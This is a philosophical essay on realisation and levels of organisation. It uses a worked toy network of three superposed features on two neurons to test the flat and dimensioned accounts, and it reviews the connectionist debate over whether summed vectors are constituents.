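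Kim's argument against multiply realised kinds has a similar structure. He reasoned that if two realisers are really different, they must have different causal powers. Since a realised property gets its powers from its realiser, its instances must differ in their powers too, which makes the property unsuitable for scientific laws. Aizawa and Gillett answer that on the dimensioned view, parts can contribute different powers and still jointly produce the same power in the whole.

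Their answer is right, but a flat account doesn't commit us to Kim's conclusion either. On Shoemaker's account, crimson and scarlet can both realise red, even though they differ in their other powers. One could say the same of the two ways of focusing. The choice between accounts therefore affects whether we compare properties of the eye or of its parts, but it doesn't alone settle how many realisations there are.

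The count also depends on how finely one describes the shared property. Mark Couch, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that the two eyes have different pigments and retinas, respond to different stimuli and have different reaction times. He concludes that their functions are similar but not identical. This is a good objection to the claim that mammals and octopuses have exactly the same visual capacity, but a weaker one to the claim that both can focus.

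### Several properties for one realiser

The converse of multiple realisation is one-to-many realisation, in which one lower-level property helps to realise several higher-level properties. In a 1974 passage that Aizawa and Gillett quote, Fodor suggests something similar, that a neural structure might serve many psychological functions at different times, depending on what the organism is doing. He expected this to hinder attempts to pair structures with functions as much as multiple realisation would.

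In the 1970s the philosopher David Hull argued that genetics has both patterns. Mendelian genetics classifies the versions of a gene by patterns of inheritance, for example as dominant or recessive, while molecular genetics classifies them by their chemistry. A version can be dominant because one copy makes enough of a useful protein, or because it makes a faulty protein that interferes with the normal one. One Mendelian kind therefore corresponds to several molecular kinds. Conversely, one molecular kind can correspond to more than one Mendelian kind. A mutation that stops a gene from making its protein is usually recessive, because the other copy makes enough, but such a mutation is dominant if the other copy can't make enough. Neither vocabulary can therefore be translated term by term into the other.

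Neuroscientists call these patterns degeneracy and pluripotentiality. Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, explains that degeneracy, a term from immunology, is the ability of different structures to perform the same function. Pluripotentiality is the ability of one structure to perform more than one function. She argues that degeneracy gives philosophers an empirical version of multiple realisation, which they can test on existing brains without speculating about hypothetical beings such as Martians.

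Her main evidence comes from the neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston. In 2002 they compared brain scans of healthy people with scans of patients who had brain damage but still performed normally on tasks such as naming pictures. The damage was in areas that were active when healthy people did the tasks, and the patients used entirely different areas. Price and Friston concluded that none of the areas active in the healthy people was necessary for the tasks.

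Neuroscientists can measure the degree of degeneracy by how many brain areas must be damaged before a person loses an ability. But Figdor points out that if two networks can each perform a function and they share an area, damage to that area alone may abolish the function. Someone who looked only at the effect of the damage would then conclude that the function had one realiser when it had two.

Broca's area is a likely example of pluripotentiality. It has long been associated with speech, but it also seems to be involved in the syntax of language and music, the perception of rhythmic motion, and visual search. Figdor thinks that pluripotentiality and degeneracy tend to occur together. For example, if one structure takes over another's function after an injury, the function has had two realisers and the surviving structure now has two functions. She adds that an area common to two networks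 may contribute something different to each, so we can know that an area is involved in a function without knowing what it does there.

### Sharing across systems, over time and at once

The phrase "one structure serves several functions" can describe three different situations, and only one of them casts doubt on the idea that each higher-level property has its own realisers.

The same type of lower-level property sometimes serves different functions in different systems. Springs of the same stiffness can drive a clock and close a door. Similarly, in Hull's example, the same molecular kind of mutation has different effects in different genes. Only the type is shared, since the clock and the door have separate springs, and the stiffness of each spring helps to realise one thing.

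In other cases a single part serves different functions at different times. One can use a coin to pay for coffee in the morning and to turn a screw in the afternoon. This is what Fodor had in mind, and a structure that serves different functions in different networks could be another example. At any moment, though, one can still list the properties that realise the part's current function, and none of them also realises another function.

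Finally, one instance of a property may help to realise two properties at the same time. When the two-neuron layer received a French sentence about money, the first neuron had an activation of 7. That single activation simultaneously contributed 4.2 to the French readout and 5.6 to the money readout.

Only this simultaneous sharing prevents us from sorting the lower-level property instances into separate groups, one for each higher-level property. It also makes the realisers hard to isolate in practice, because changing the neuron's activation to study the French feature will usually change the money feature too.

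Findings about brain areas provide little evidence of simultaneous sharing. Figdor notes that the usual scanning methods measure the combined activity of millions of neurons in a few cubic millimetres, and at best take a sample every few seconds. An area that seems to serve two functions may therefore contain two groups of neurons, one for each function, or one group that switches between functions faster than the scanner can detect. Researchers don't have this difficulty with artificial networks, because they can read the activation of every neuron on every input.

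Simultaneous sharing is fairly common outside brains and networks. The strong bonds between a diamond's atoms, for example, help to realise both its hardness and its ability to conduct heat. Gillett's definition allows this, because it concerns one realised property at a time and doesn't require the realisers to contribute to that property alone. We therefore have to drop the assumption that finding the realisers of a property means finding a part of the system devoted to it.

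It is harder to say what distinguishes two properties that have exactly the same realisers. Hardness and heat conduction differ because scratching glass and carrying heat are different powers. The French and money features depend on the same two activations, but later neurons detect them using different weights. If the weights distinguish the features, perhaps they belong among the realisers too. A feature's realisers would then include properties of something outside the layer that carries it.

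### Complex realisation

Some philosophers think such mixed sets of realisers are common. Angela Potochnik uses the term "complex realisation" for cases where the realisers form no natural group and may not lie at one level. Potochnik and McGill (2012), in *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization*, give the example of a fish that looks like a fallen leaf on a stream bed.

The fish's camouflage depends partly on its shape, the colours and arrangement of its pigmented cells, and the fact that it lies on its side. It depends just as much on the stream, which must contain leaf litter of suitable size, colour and variety. It also depends on the predators, which must live in the water, be active by day and hunt by sight, because looking like a leaf offers no protection against an animal that hunts by smell. Together these properties determine that the fish is camouflaged, but no science studies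 them as a group, and many of them aren't properties of the fish or its parts.

A defender of the dimensioned account could keep the shape and pigment as realisers and treat the litter and predators as background conditions. The definition allows this, but it's hard to see a principled reason for it here, since changing the litter can remove the camouflage as surely as changing the pigment does. But camouflage is a relation between an animal and its surroundings, so we would expect some of its realisers to be outside the animal. The example doesn't show that the same is true of a muscle's strength or a diamond's hardness. Whether a feature is more like camouflage or hardness depends on whether being available to later units is part of what makes it that feature.

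Potochnik and McGill also conclude that lower-level explanations don't gain special authority from the fact that everything depends on its physical basis. Reductionists often argue that these explanations are better because lower-level properties determine higher-level ones, but a lower-level explanation often includes only a few of the properties that do the determining. An account of the fish's pigment cells may be correct and useful while omitting most of what makes the fish camouflaged.

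### The dispute over levels

Complex realisation is part of Potochnik and McGill's case against levels of organisation, the familiar picture in which molecules make up cells, cells make up tissues, tissues make up organs, and so on. They accept that wholes have parts and that the properties of wholes depend on lower-level properties, but deny that these relations sort the world into layers. Tissues consist of both cells and the large molecules that hold the cells together. A single-celled organism has no cells as parts, while a mammal's parts include both organs and blood cells that act individually.

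Causes also act across layers. One animal can affect another through a scent molecule, through a sperm cell, or by eating it. Potochnik and McGill recommend thinking about scale, which is continuous. For instance, the numbers of two bird species may be negatively related across ten metres, because the birds compete for nesting sites, but positively related across ten kilometres, because both prefer coniferous forest.

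Aizawa and Gillett's test for multiple realisation requires both sets of realisers to be at the same level, which is a problem if there are no general levels. Camouflage, for instance, looks like an excellent example of multiple realisation. One animal hides with pigmented cells, another with its overall shape, and a third with materials from its surroundings. But these realisers seem to be at different levels, so the test would exclude camouflage.

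Rupert (2022), in *Mixed-grain Property Collaboration*, argues that multiple realisation should be abandoned along with levels. He points out that philosophers from Fodor onwards have described realisation as a relation between families of properties at different levels, each with its own science. Scientists don't work within such families. A scientist modelling the activity inside a neuron may include terms for the effects of other neurons without worrying whether these belong to a higher level. Even the data may have no definite level. When someone presses a key in a psychology experiment, it isn't clear whether the behaviour belongs to the person or the finger, and the science doesn't depend on the answer.

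Rupert proposes replacing multiple realisation with multiple explainability. Suppose a model that refers to some psychological property makes good predictions about both people and octopuses. If the explanation of why the model works differs between the two, the property is multiply explainable. These explanations needn't follow a single pattern or match each component of the model with something more basic.

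Rupert makes a strong case against defining realisation by the boundaries between sciences, but the dimensioned definition mentions only an individual and its constituents, not levels. The bonds between a diamond's atoms would make the diamond hard even if chemists and physicists had never divided their work, and however many scales their models combined. The test for multiple realisation does need levels, to exclude cases in which scientists have merely described the same basis in more detail.

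Carl Craver defends levels by defining them separately for each mechanism. On his account, something is at a lower level than a mechanism only if it is part of that mechanism and its activity contributes to what the mechanism does. A rat's memory for places depends partly on its hippocampus, where connections between cells grow stronger as the rat learns. Certain receptor molecules contribute to the strengthening. This gives a series of levels for spatial memory, but it doesn't place the hippocampus above or below anything in the kidney. The account also allows for tissues that contain both cells and loose molecules, since both can contribute to the same activity.

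Local levels fit realisation well, because they depend on parts and their contributions, but they don't solve the problem with Aizawa and Gillett's test. For Craver, two things are at the same level only in the weak sense that they belong to the same mechanism and neither is part of the other. The test has to compare the parts of a mammal's eye with the parts of an octopus's eye, and these belong to different mechanisms. Relevance seems a better basis for that comparison.

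Local levels face a problem when two ways of dividing up a mechanism place the same part at different levels. Craver and William Bechtel hold that causes act only within a level, and that levels are related as part and whole. Neuron A normally affects neuron B by releasing chemicals at a synapse, which puts them at the same level. But groups of neurons also produce electrical fields, which can make a single neuron more or less likely to fire. If A belongs to a group whose field affects B, the field is at B's level and A, as part of what produces the field, is below it. A is then both at B's level and below it in the same mechanism.

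This effect of fields, known as ephaptic coupling, occurs in nervous tissue. In 2019, Chiang and colleagues cut through tissue from the hippocampus so that no synapses connected the two sides, and slow waves of activity still crossed the gap. Neuroscientists disagree about how much ephaptic coupling matters in healthy brains. If it occurs only in disease, Craver could assign it to a separate mechanism with its own levels. If it contributes to normal computation, he has to give up either the rule that causes stay within a level or the idea that each mechanism has a single correct set of levels.

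Neither concession would undermine realisation by parts. A still belongs to the group that produces the field, and its activity still helps to realise the field's strength. But there would be no general answer to whether A is one level below B. The same would be true in an artificial network that researchers could divide into components in more than one way. To show that a neuron is at a lower level than a feature, they would have to specify the activity they think both contribute to, and show that the neuron's contribution is part of the feature's.

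## A worked case: three features carried by two neurons

A layer with two neurons and three features is small enough to work through by hand, and it raises most of the questions about realisation that larger networks do. Philosophers don't seem to have applied Gillett's dimensioned view to superposition in print. So the applications below, including those of the rival accounts, are new reasoning from published definitions, and the philosophers who wrote those definitions might not accept them.

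### The network and its states

Suppose a network monitors three lamps, one red, one green and one blue, each of which is usually off. Its input *x* is a list of three brightnesses between 0 and 1. Two neurons, A and B, carry this information to three output units, which should reproduce the brightnesses. Elhage and colleagues studied networks of this form:

h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here *h* is the activation vector of the two neurons, and the columns of the matrix W are the directions of the three features. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, so each output unit's weights are the direction of its own feature. The constants *b* are all zero in this example, so output = ReLU(WᵀWx). Using one matrix for both steps is a simplification that Elhage and colleagues chose partly because it makes clear which direction belongs to which feature.

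The red feature has direction (1, 0), the green feature (−1/2, √3/2) and the blue feature (−1/2, −√3/2), where √3/2 is about 0.866. These directions have length 1 and point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Ivanitskiy and colleagues, who use the same three directions to represent colours, note that three directions in a plane can't be further apart. The dot product of any two is −1/2, so each lamp subtracts half its brightness from the readouts of the other two:

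red readout = red brightness − ½ (green brightness + blue brightness)

The table gives the results for lamps that are either off or at full brightness.

| Lamps on | Neuron A | Neuron B | Readouts (red, green, blue) | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.866 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
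| Green and blue | −1 | 0 | −1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only the red lamp is on, the network's output is exactly right, because the ReLU removes the negative interference in the green and blue readouts. When the red and green lamps are both on, the red and green outputs are each half what they should be. When all three are on, their contributions cancel and both neurons are at 0, just as they are when the room is dark, so no later unit could distinguish the two cases from these activations.

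The three readouts always add up to zero, so they can never all be positive. The layer preserves the differences between the brightnesses but loses their average, so brightening every lamp by the same amount doesn't change the readouts. Elhage and colleagues point out that the average is the best thing to lose if the features are equally important and equally rare, since it matters most when all of them are active at once.

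### Two thirds of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues also define the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The numerator is the squared length of the feature's direction. The hat marks that direction scaled to length 1, and the denominator sums every feature's squared overlap with it, including the feature's own. For the red feature this gives 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3. The green and blue features also get 2/3 each, so the three shares add up to the layer's two dimensions. Two features that point in opposite directions along a single neuron get half a dimension each.

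The squares of the features' entries can be used to assign each feature a share of each neuron, though this doesn't establish that the feature occupies that fraction of the neuron. For the red, green and blue features, the squared entries are 1, ¼ and ¼ for neuron A, and 0, ¾ and ¾ for neuron B. Scaling each list to add up to 1 gives the red feature two thirds of A and none of B, and gives the green and blue features each a sixth of A and half of B. Each feature's shares therefore add up to two thirds of a neuron.

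But these fractions don't correspond to any division inside a neuron. Neuron A has a single activation, no portion of which belongs to the red feature. When only the red lamp is on, A has an activation of 1 and the red output is exactly right, so the red feature isn't confined to two thirds of anything. The formula depends only on the lengths of the directions and the angles between them, so a feature's share of a dimension measures how far its direction overlaps with those of other features, wherever the neurons' axes lie.

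### One state with two features

The flat view requires a single individual that has both the realising property and the realised one. The obvious candidate is the layer, meaning A and B together. When the red and green lamps are on, the layer has the property of being in the state (0.5, 0.866), and it also has the red feature active and the green feature active. The question is whether the first property realises the other two.

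On the functional-role version, having the red feature active means having some property that plays a certain causal role. Endicott describes such roles as having a backward-looking side, concerning causes, and a forward-looking side, concerning effects. Here, the red lamp tends to bring the property about, and the property tends to raise the red output. The state (0.5, 0.866) occupies both this role and the corresponding role for green.

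This is a problem for Kim, who treats "having a property that plays the role" as another way of picking out the occupant. If the occupant is the whole state, then having the red feature active and having the green feature active are, on this input, one property under two descriptions. That is hard to accept, because the two features carry information about different lamps. Functionalists who distinguish the role from its occupant don't have this problem, and Kim could avoid it by choosing a more specific occupant than the whole state.

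On Shoemaker's version, a state realises a feature if the feature's powers are a proper subset of the state's powers. Whether the state (0.5, 0.866) realises the red feature depends on which power defines that feature. The layer can raise the red output to 1 when the red lamp is on alone, but only to 0.5 in this state. If the defining power is to raise the red output to 1, the state doesn't realise the red feature, even though the lamp is at full brightness; it does if the power is only to make that output positive.

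On the weaker reading, the state realises both features, and their sets of powers overlap. Each feature helps raise its own output, and both help hold down the blue one. Together they take the blue readout to −1, so even a blue lamp at full brightness would only bring it back to 0. Shoemaker's definition allows such overlaps because it compares each realised property only with its realiser. The case is still unusual because the green feature halves the power of the red one, whereas being round doesn't make a ball any less red.

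The weaker reading also has an odd consequence: when the lamps differ in brightness, one can be on without its feature counting as active. Suppose the red lamp is at 1 and the green lamp at 0.4. The green readout is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the green output is 0 and the green feature doesn't count as active. This seems acceptable because the feature is an aspect of the network's activity and the lamp is not.

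### The contributions of A and B

The dimensioned view looks for the realisers among the properties of the parts, in this case the activations of A and B. When the red and green lamps are on, the neurons contribute to the two readouts as follows:

red readout = (1 × 0.5) + (0 × 0.866) = 0.5 + 0 = 0.5

green readout = (−0.5 × 0.5) + (0.866 × 0.866) = −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5

Neuron B contributes nothing to the red readout, so its activation is not one of the red feature's realisers. The dimensioned view is more selective here than the flat view, on which the realiser was the state of the whole layer. Neuron A is a harder case. It adds 0.5 to the red readout but subtracts 0.25 from the green one, so it is unclear whether its activation helps to realise the green feature.

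One reason to say no is that the green feature would be stronger without A. If A were at 0, the green readout would rise to 0.75. We wouldn't normally count scar tissue among the things that give a muscle its strength. On the other hand, some parts contribute by holding others back. The escapement of a pendulum clock repeatedly stops the gears, but it is one of the parts that enable the clock to keep time, because the gears have to turn at a certain rate.

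Neuron A resembles the escapement only in that the value of the green readout, 0.5, depends on A as much as on B, and the green output unit receives that value. But the escapement makes the clock right, while A moves the green output further from the true brightness of 1. It seems best to count A's activation among the realisers of the green feature's having strength 0.5, but not of its being active at all. The definition permits both answers because they concern different properties, with different defining powers.

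Neuron A can strengthen or weaken the green feature, depending on the red lamp. When the green lamp is on alone, A has an activation of −0.5 and contributes (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 to the green readout, and B contributes the remaining 0.75. If the green lamp stays at full brightness as the red one gets brighter, A's contribution is 0.25 minus half the red brightness. It reaches zero when the red lamp is at half brightness and is negative after that. So the set of neurons that help to realise the green feature can change with the brightness of the other lamps. Gillett's definition allows for this because it concerns particular instances of properties, but a general claim such as "the green feature is made of A and B" leaves it out.

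Splitting A's activation into components does not restore a permanent list, because the components no longer exist separately when the output units act. With the red and green lamps on, the red lamp contributes 1 to the activation and the green lamp contributes −0.5, which gives 0.5. This correctly describes how the activation came about, and the green lamp's component always helps the green readout. But Gillett's realisers have to be instances of properties that something actually has, and A has only the property of being at 0.5. Similarly, an account that started empty contains £50 after a deposit of £100 and a withdrawal of £50, and nobody can spend the original £100.

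Endicott's own part-whole account also requires a recognisable kind of explanation. The explanation here is close to the aggregate end of his spectrum, because the neurons' contributions add up. But the neurons aren't interchangeable, because their output weights differ. If A and B exchanged activations, giving the state (0.866, 0.5), the green readout would fall from 0.5 to 0.

### A structural property for each feature

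Endicott's combined account adds a structural property of the whole, which plays the feature's role in virtue of the properties of the parts. The whole state (0.5, 0.866) is one candidate, but it would be the structural property for both red and green, so it wouldn't help to distinguish them.

A better choice is the state's position along each feature's direction. The layer is at 0.5 along the red direction and at 0.5 along the green direction. These are two properties, since a layer can have either without the other, and this layer has both in virtue of the activations of A and B. This case fits almost literally Piccinini's idea in *Composition, Realization, and Constitutive Explanation* that higher-level properties are aspects of their realisers. He adds that understanding a higher-level property requires knowing which aspect of its realiser it is, and here a direction specifies the aspect.

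A position along the red direction differs from the red feature because the position depends only on the activations, while the feature's role also depends on the red output unit. If an engineer changed that unit's weights, the layer would still be at 0.5 along the red direction, but this might no longer have any particular effect on the red output.

Gillett's complaint that structural properties are profligate applies with some force here. The state has a position along each of the infinitely many directions in the plane. Along (0.6, 0.8), for example, it is at about 0.99. No output unit uses that number, and it would be odd to say it realised a fourth feature. To explain why the red direction matters and (0.6, 0.8) doesn't, we have to mention the units that receive the activations.

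### The output weights

Endicott's earlier work suggests a way to include such units. To accommodate one-to-many realisation, he proposed treating a realiser as only part of a sufficient condition. The same lower-level property can then determine different higher-level properties under different further conditions. In this network, an activation of 0.5 in A corresponds to red and green when B is at 0.866, and to red and blue when B is at −0.866.

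That explains how A can help to realise different features on different inputs, but not yet how one state can realise red and green at the same time. As with the French and money features, the difference lies in the weights of later units, which are (1, 0) for the red output unit and (−0.5, 0.866) for the green one.

Suppose we change the red output unit's weights from (1, 0) to (1, 0.577). When the red and green lamps are on, its readout is now 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is the correct brightness. The green lamp no longer interferes with the red readout, but the blue lamp interferes twice as much as before. Neuron B, which previously contributed nothing to the red readout, now contributes half of it. Neither neuron's activation has changed, so whether B helps to realise the red feature depends on a weight outside the layer.

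It doesn't follow that the weights are realisers. A key has the power to open a particular door because of its shape, and changing the lock would remove that power without altering the key. Most people would still say that the key's shape realises the power and that the lock is a condition for it. The output weights of a trained network can also be treated as a condition, since they stay the same from one input to the next. There is less reason to treat them this way when comparing two networks whose weights differ.

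### Sparsity as a background condition

Given the output weights, the state of the layer determines all three readouts but not which lamps are on. In the most extreme case, a dark room and a room with all three lamps lit both give (0, 0). Ivanitskiy and colleagues observe that a dark red, with brightnesses (1/3, 0, 0), gives the same state as a medium salmon, (1, 2/3, 2/3).

The ambiguity disappears if at most two lamps are on. Two inputs give the same state only if every lamp's brightness differs between them by the same amount. Exactly one of the inputs that share a state has its dimmest lamp at 0, so knowing that at least one lamp is off is enough to work out the brightness of all three. The method is to subtract the lowest readout from all three readouts and divide the results by 1.5. With the red and green lamps on, the readouts 0.5, 0.5 and −1 become 1.5, 1.5 and 0, and then 1, 1 and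 0.

These are the correct brightnesses, whereas the network's own outputs were only half as large. The method also recovers the green lamp at 0.4, which the output unit missed. The information was therefore still in the layer, but interference limited how much of it the output units could extract with a single weighted sum and a ReLU. If every lamp is either off or fully on, the output units identify the right lamps whenever no more than two are on. The theorems of Ivanitskiy and colleagues imply that two is the limit for this arrangement, whatever constants one adds to the readouts.

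"Sparsity" can mean that at most two lamps are on in the present input, or that each lamp is rarely on. Only the first could be a background condition, in Gillett's later definition, for what the layer does on that input, like the temperature at which a protein in the retina keeps its shape. The second is a statistic. If each lamp is independently on at one moment in 20, all three are on at one moment in 8,000, and the state (0, 0) comes from a dark room 6,859 times as often as from three lit lamps. This explains why the arrangement is useful, but how often the lamps are on at other times makes no difference to what A and B do now.

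Sparsity works differently from temperature. Heating the protein changes what it can do, whereas turning on the third lamp changes only which state the layer is in, not what any state does. The state (0, 0) produces three zeros whether the lamps are all on or all off. The layer's power to raise the red output therefore doesn't depend on sparsity.

Sparsity is a condition for the more demanding power to make the outputs correspond to the lamps. A tree's rings show its age only if it has grown one ring each year, and the layer's state shows which lamps are on only if at least one is off. But rings don't realise a tree's age, so indicating something isn't enough to realise it. The case for including sparsity depends on the definition of a feature. If being the red feature requires standing for the red lamp, and that requires a reliable correspondence, then the layer has the red feature partly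 because of how the lamps behave.

On that definition, the example looks like complex realisation. The relevant facts include the activations of two neurons, the weights of units in another layer, and the behaviour of some lamps outside the network, a mixed group like the realisers of the fish's camouflage. If the red feature is defined only as whatever gives the layer the power to raise the red output, the lamps are irrelevant and the weights can be treated as background conditions. The activations are then the only realisers, and the case is not especially complex. Both definitions are defensible, but identifying the realisers by the narrow one doesn't explain why the feature stands for the red lamp.

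The example also supports Potochnik's challenge, in *Levels of Explanation Reconceived*, to the assumption that higher-level explanations are more general than lower-level ones. The rule that an active red feature means a lit red lamp applies to infinitely many combinations of activations, and would still apply if different neurons carried the feature. But the rule can miss a lamp when several are on. The arithmetic of A and B covers those inputs too, although it applies only to this network.

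### Turning the axes

Because the layer has not yet applied a non-linear function to A and B, its axes are arbitrary, like those of word embeddings. Rotating all three directions anticlockwise by 30 degrees moves the red feature to (0.866, 0.5), the green to (−0.866, 0.5) and the blue to (0, −1). If O is the rotation matrix, the new weights are OW. Elhage and colleagues note that (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. The outputs are therefore the same for every input.

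The individual neurons now contribute quite differently. When the red and green lamps are on, the state is (0, 1). A contributes nothing to either readout and B contributes 0.5 to both, so neither neuron weakens the green feature any more. The red feature now uses both neurons instead of only A, and the blue feature uses only B instead of both. Each feature still has two thirds of a dimension.

It was therefore a little misleading to ask whether a neuron that weakens the green feature is among its realisers. The dimensioned view gives a definite answer for each version of the network, and the two versions contain different numbers, but this difference doesn't affect any output. If the list of realisers changes while the outputs stay the same, the list mostly reflects how someone chose the coordinates.

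A and B aren't neurons in the strict sense that Elhage and colleagues prefer, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) restricts the word "neuron" in much the same way. The paper also calls polysemanticity and distributed representation local notions, because one can demonstrate them by studying a single neuron or feature. It calls superposition a global notion, because demonstrating it requires finding more features than neurons. The rotation fits this distinction, since it made the red feature distributed, but the layer had three features in two dimensions both before and after.

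Williams and colleagues argue more generally against looking for a single true decomposition of a network. They favour using several models that divide the network in different ways and suit different explanatory aims. That is good advice when the descriptions reveal different things. The choice between these two sets of axes matters even less, because every explanation of the outputs in terms of one set translates exactly into the other.

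A non-linear function on each neuron removes this freedom. Elhage and colleagues add one by changing the equation for the layer to h = ReLU(Wx). In the original version of the example, the green lamp alone gives the state (−0.5, 0.866) before the ReLU and (0, 0.866) after it. The outputs are 0 for red, 0.75 for green and 0 for blue, so the green lamp can still be identified. In the rotated version, the same lamp gives (−0.866, 0.5) before the ReLU and (0, 0.5) after it. The red and green outputs are then both 0.25, the same as for a dim mixture of red and green.

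Neither network would be much use, since both lose the blue lamp entirely, and training would presumably find better weights. But the example shows why the non-linear function matters to the dimensioned view. With this function, whether a neuron's sum is above or below zero affects the outputs, and rotating the axes would change which sums are below zero. This is a good reason to regard A and B as the parts and to ask what each contributes.

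### One realisation or many?

Many states of the original layer give a green readout of 0.5. With the red and green lamps on, A contributes −0.25 and B contributes 0.75. With the green and blue lamps on, the state is (−1, 0), and A contributes the whole 0.5. In the state (0, 0.577), B contributes the whole 0.5. These states lie on a straight line, and moving along it changes the two neurons' contributions by equal and opposite amounts.

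Aizawa and Gillett's test seems to imply that this is multiple realisation, because the sets of activations differ, are at the same level if any are, and give the layer the same power to raise the green output to 0.5. However, the line contains infinitely many states, so the green feature would have infinitely many realisations in a layer of two neurons. Two people carrying a 20-kilogram table may bear 12 and 8 kilograms, or 10 each, but nobody would call each division of the weight a new way of carrying the table.

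The rotation gives a more principled reason to call this mere variation. If we rotate the axes so that one lies along the green direction, every state on the line has an activation of 0.5 in one neuron. The other neuron's activation varies but, like the colour of a corkscrew, is irrelevant, because it doesn't affect the green readout. A difference between realisers that disappears under a harmless change of coordinates is a poor reason to count them separately.

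Endicott's structural properties lead to the same conclusion. He points out that defenders of the flat view can also recognise multiple realisation, when different structural properties play the same causal role. Here, though, all the states share one relevant structural property, being at 0.5 along the green direction. The conclusion could be different in a layer that applies a non-linear function to each neuron. If such a layer carried the green feature on one group of neurons in some contexts and on another group in others, no rotation would make the two cases alike.

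### What "composed of neurons" can mean

Polger and Shapiro argue that if pain is a property, it can't be made of a physical object, and that asking what a property is made of is like asking what numbers are made of. It is easy to make this mistake with features, because having the green feature active is a property of the layer. When someone turns off the lamps, the layer still has A and B as its parts, but the green feature is no longer active. Neurons can compose the layer because neurons and layers are both individuals, but they can't in the same sense compose a condition that the layer is in.

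A feature's direction is a weighted sum of the neurons' axes, and this may be all that people mean when they say features are composed of neurons. The green direction, for example, is −0.5 times the axis of A plus 0.866 times the axis of B. But the axis of B is also 0.577 times the green direction minus 0.577 times the blue one. As with the French and money features, being able to calculate in both directions doesn't show which depends on which.

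The phrase makes better sense as a claim about realisation. The neurons' activations jointly give the layer the powers that define the feature, given the weights of the units that receive them. If the feature is defined partly by what it represents in the input, the claim also depends on how many features are active at once. It doesn't imply that any neuron belongs to just one feature, or that a neuron always helps the features it carries. It also doesn't pick out a particular set of neurons as the right parts, unless something such as a non-linear function makes the axes matter.

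Polger and Shapiro think realisers are concrete things, not properties, so they would say that the layer itself realises the green feature when it does what defines that feature, and that the neurons compose the layer. The thing that has the feature is then literally composed of neurons, but this is true whichever of the three features is active.

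## Are superposed items constituents? The argument over connectionist networks

Philosophers were arguing about shared neurons decades before large language models. In the 1980s, researchers known as connectionists began to model the mind with small neural networks. Their opponents, the classicists, held that thinking consists of operations on symbols, as in a conventional computer program. The two sides disagreed about whether the vectors that add up to an activation vector are parts of it. A related dispute was about whether facts that a network stores in the same weights can have separate effects.

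### What "distributed" meant

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) starts from local representation, in which each entity has its own unit (the paper's word for a neuron). In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units represents each entity, and each unit helps to represent many entities, so the relation between features and neurons is already many-to-many.

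However, the definition doesn't require a network to represent two entities at once. In their simplest scheme, chimpanzee and onion are alternative patterns over the same units, so it is hard to represent both together. They propose separate groups of units for the animal and for what it likes, so that the network can represent the fact that chimpanzees like onions. Within each group, entities may share units only in the sense that the same units can be used for one or the other, as a coin can be used to buy coffee or to turn a screw.

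Tim van Gelder made simultaneous sharing more central. In his thesis, *Distributed Representation*, he concluded that the essence of distribution is "semantic superposition", in which the same thing represents several contents. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* quotes his 1991 claim that this criterion excludes very many kinds of representation but covers virtually all the standard examples of distribution. The page suggests that the criterion may not always separate connectionist representations from classical ones, and gives the example of concepts represented as collections of features.

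Van Gelder's superposition doesn't require more features than neurons. The state (7, 1), which stood for a French sentence about money, counts as superposed because the same two activations represent both the language and the topic, even though the directions for these two features are at right angles.

Olah argues that "distributed representation" covers two competing strategies. The four neurons in the binary code described earlier can represent either 16 items that never occur together or four features that combine freely. They can't represent 16 features that combine freely, because that would take 65,536 states. The difference matters here because items that never occur together can't be constituents of the same whole.

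### Vectors as constituents

Anyone who can understand "the dog chased the cat" can also understand "the cat chased the dog". Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), called this ability systematic and argued that only classical symbols could explain it. On their account, the two thoughts contain the same symbols in different arrangements. In a classical machine, the expression for "A and B" literally contains an expression for "A".

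Paul Smolensky replied that a vector can have other vectors as constituents. In his tensor product representation, each item and each role an item can play has a vector. To put an item in a role, the network multiplies every entry of the item's vector by every entry of the role's vector. To represent a whole sentence, it adds up the results for all the items.

For example, let dog be (1, 2), cat (2, −1), the role of chaser (1, 1) and the role of being chased (1, −1). Then "the dog chased the cat" comes out as follows:

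dog as chaser: (1, 1, 2, 2)

cat as chased: (2, −2, −1, 1)

sum: (3, −1, 1, 3)

To find the chaser, later units can take the dot product of each half of the sum with (1, 1) and divide by 2. This gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for dog. "The cat chased the dog" gives a different sum, (3, 1, 1, −3), and the same calculation then gives the vector for cat.

Penn's lecture slides on Smolensky's method, *Tensor Product "Variable Binding" and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, list two conditions that allow exact recovery. The vectors can be at right angles and of length 1 or, less strictly, linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Feature directions can't meet either condition when features outnumber neurons. The state of a layer in superposition therefore has a unique breakdown into features only under some further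 restriction, such as sparsity.

Fodor and McLaughlin rejected Smolensky's answer in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990). They argued that a real constituent must be present whenever the whole is. But when four units are in the state (3, −1, 1, 3), nothing in the network need be in the state (1, 1, 2, 2), even if that is one of the summands. Something that isn't present can't cause anything, so the summands can't explain how the network treats the sentence.

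They also required an explanation to show why the laws that govern the system make systematicity necessary, not just that someone could build a systematic network. Hadley observes that if their analysis is correct, any other connectionist system of the time is unlikely to do better than Smolensky's.

The objection to summands is partly right. Like the original £100 in the bank account, the vectors (3, 4) for French and (4, −3) for money no longer exist separately when the layer is in the state (7, 1). Scissors can cut the "A" out of a written "A and B", but nothing can cut (3, 4) out of (7, 1), which is also the sum of (5, 0) and (2, 1), and of infinitely many other pairs.

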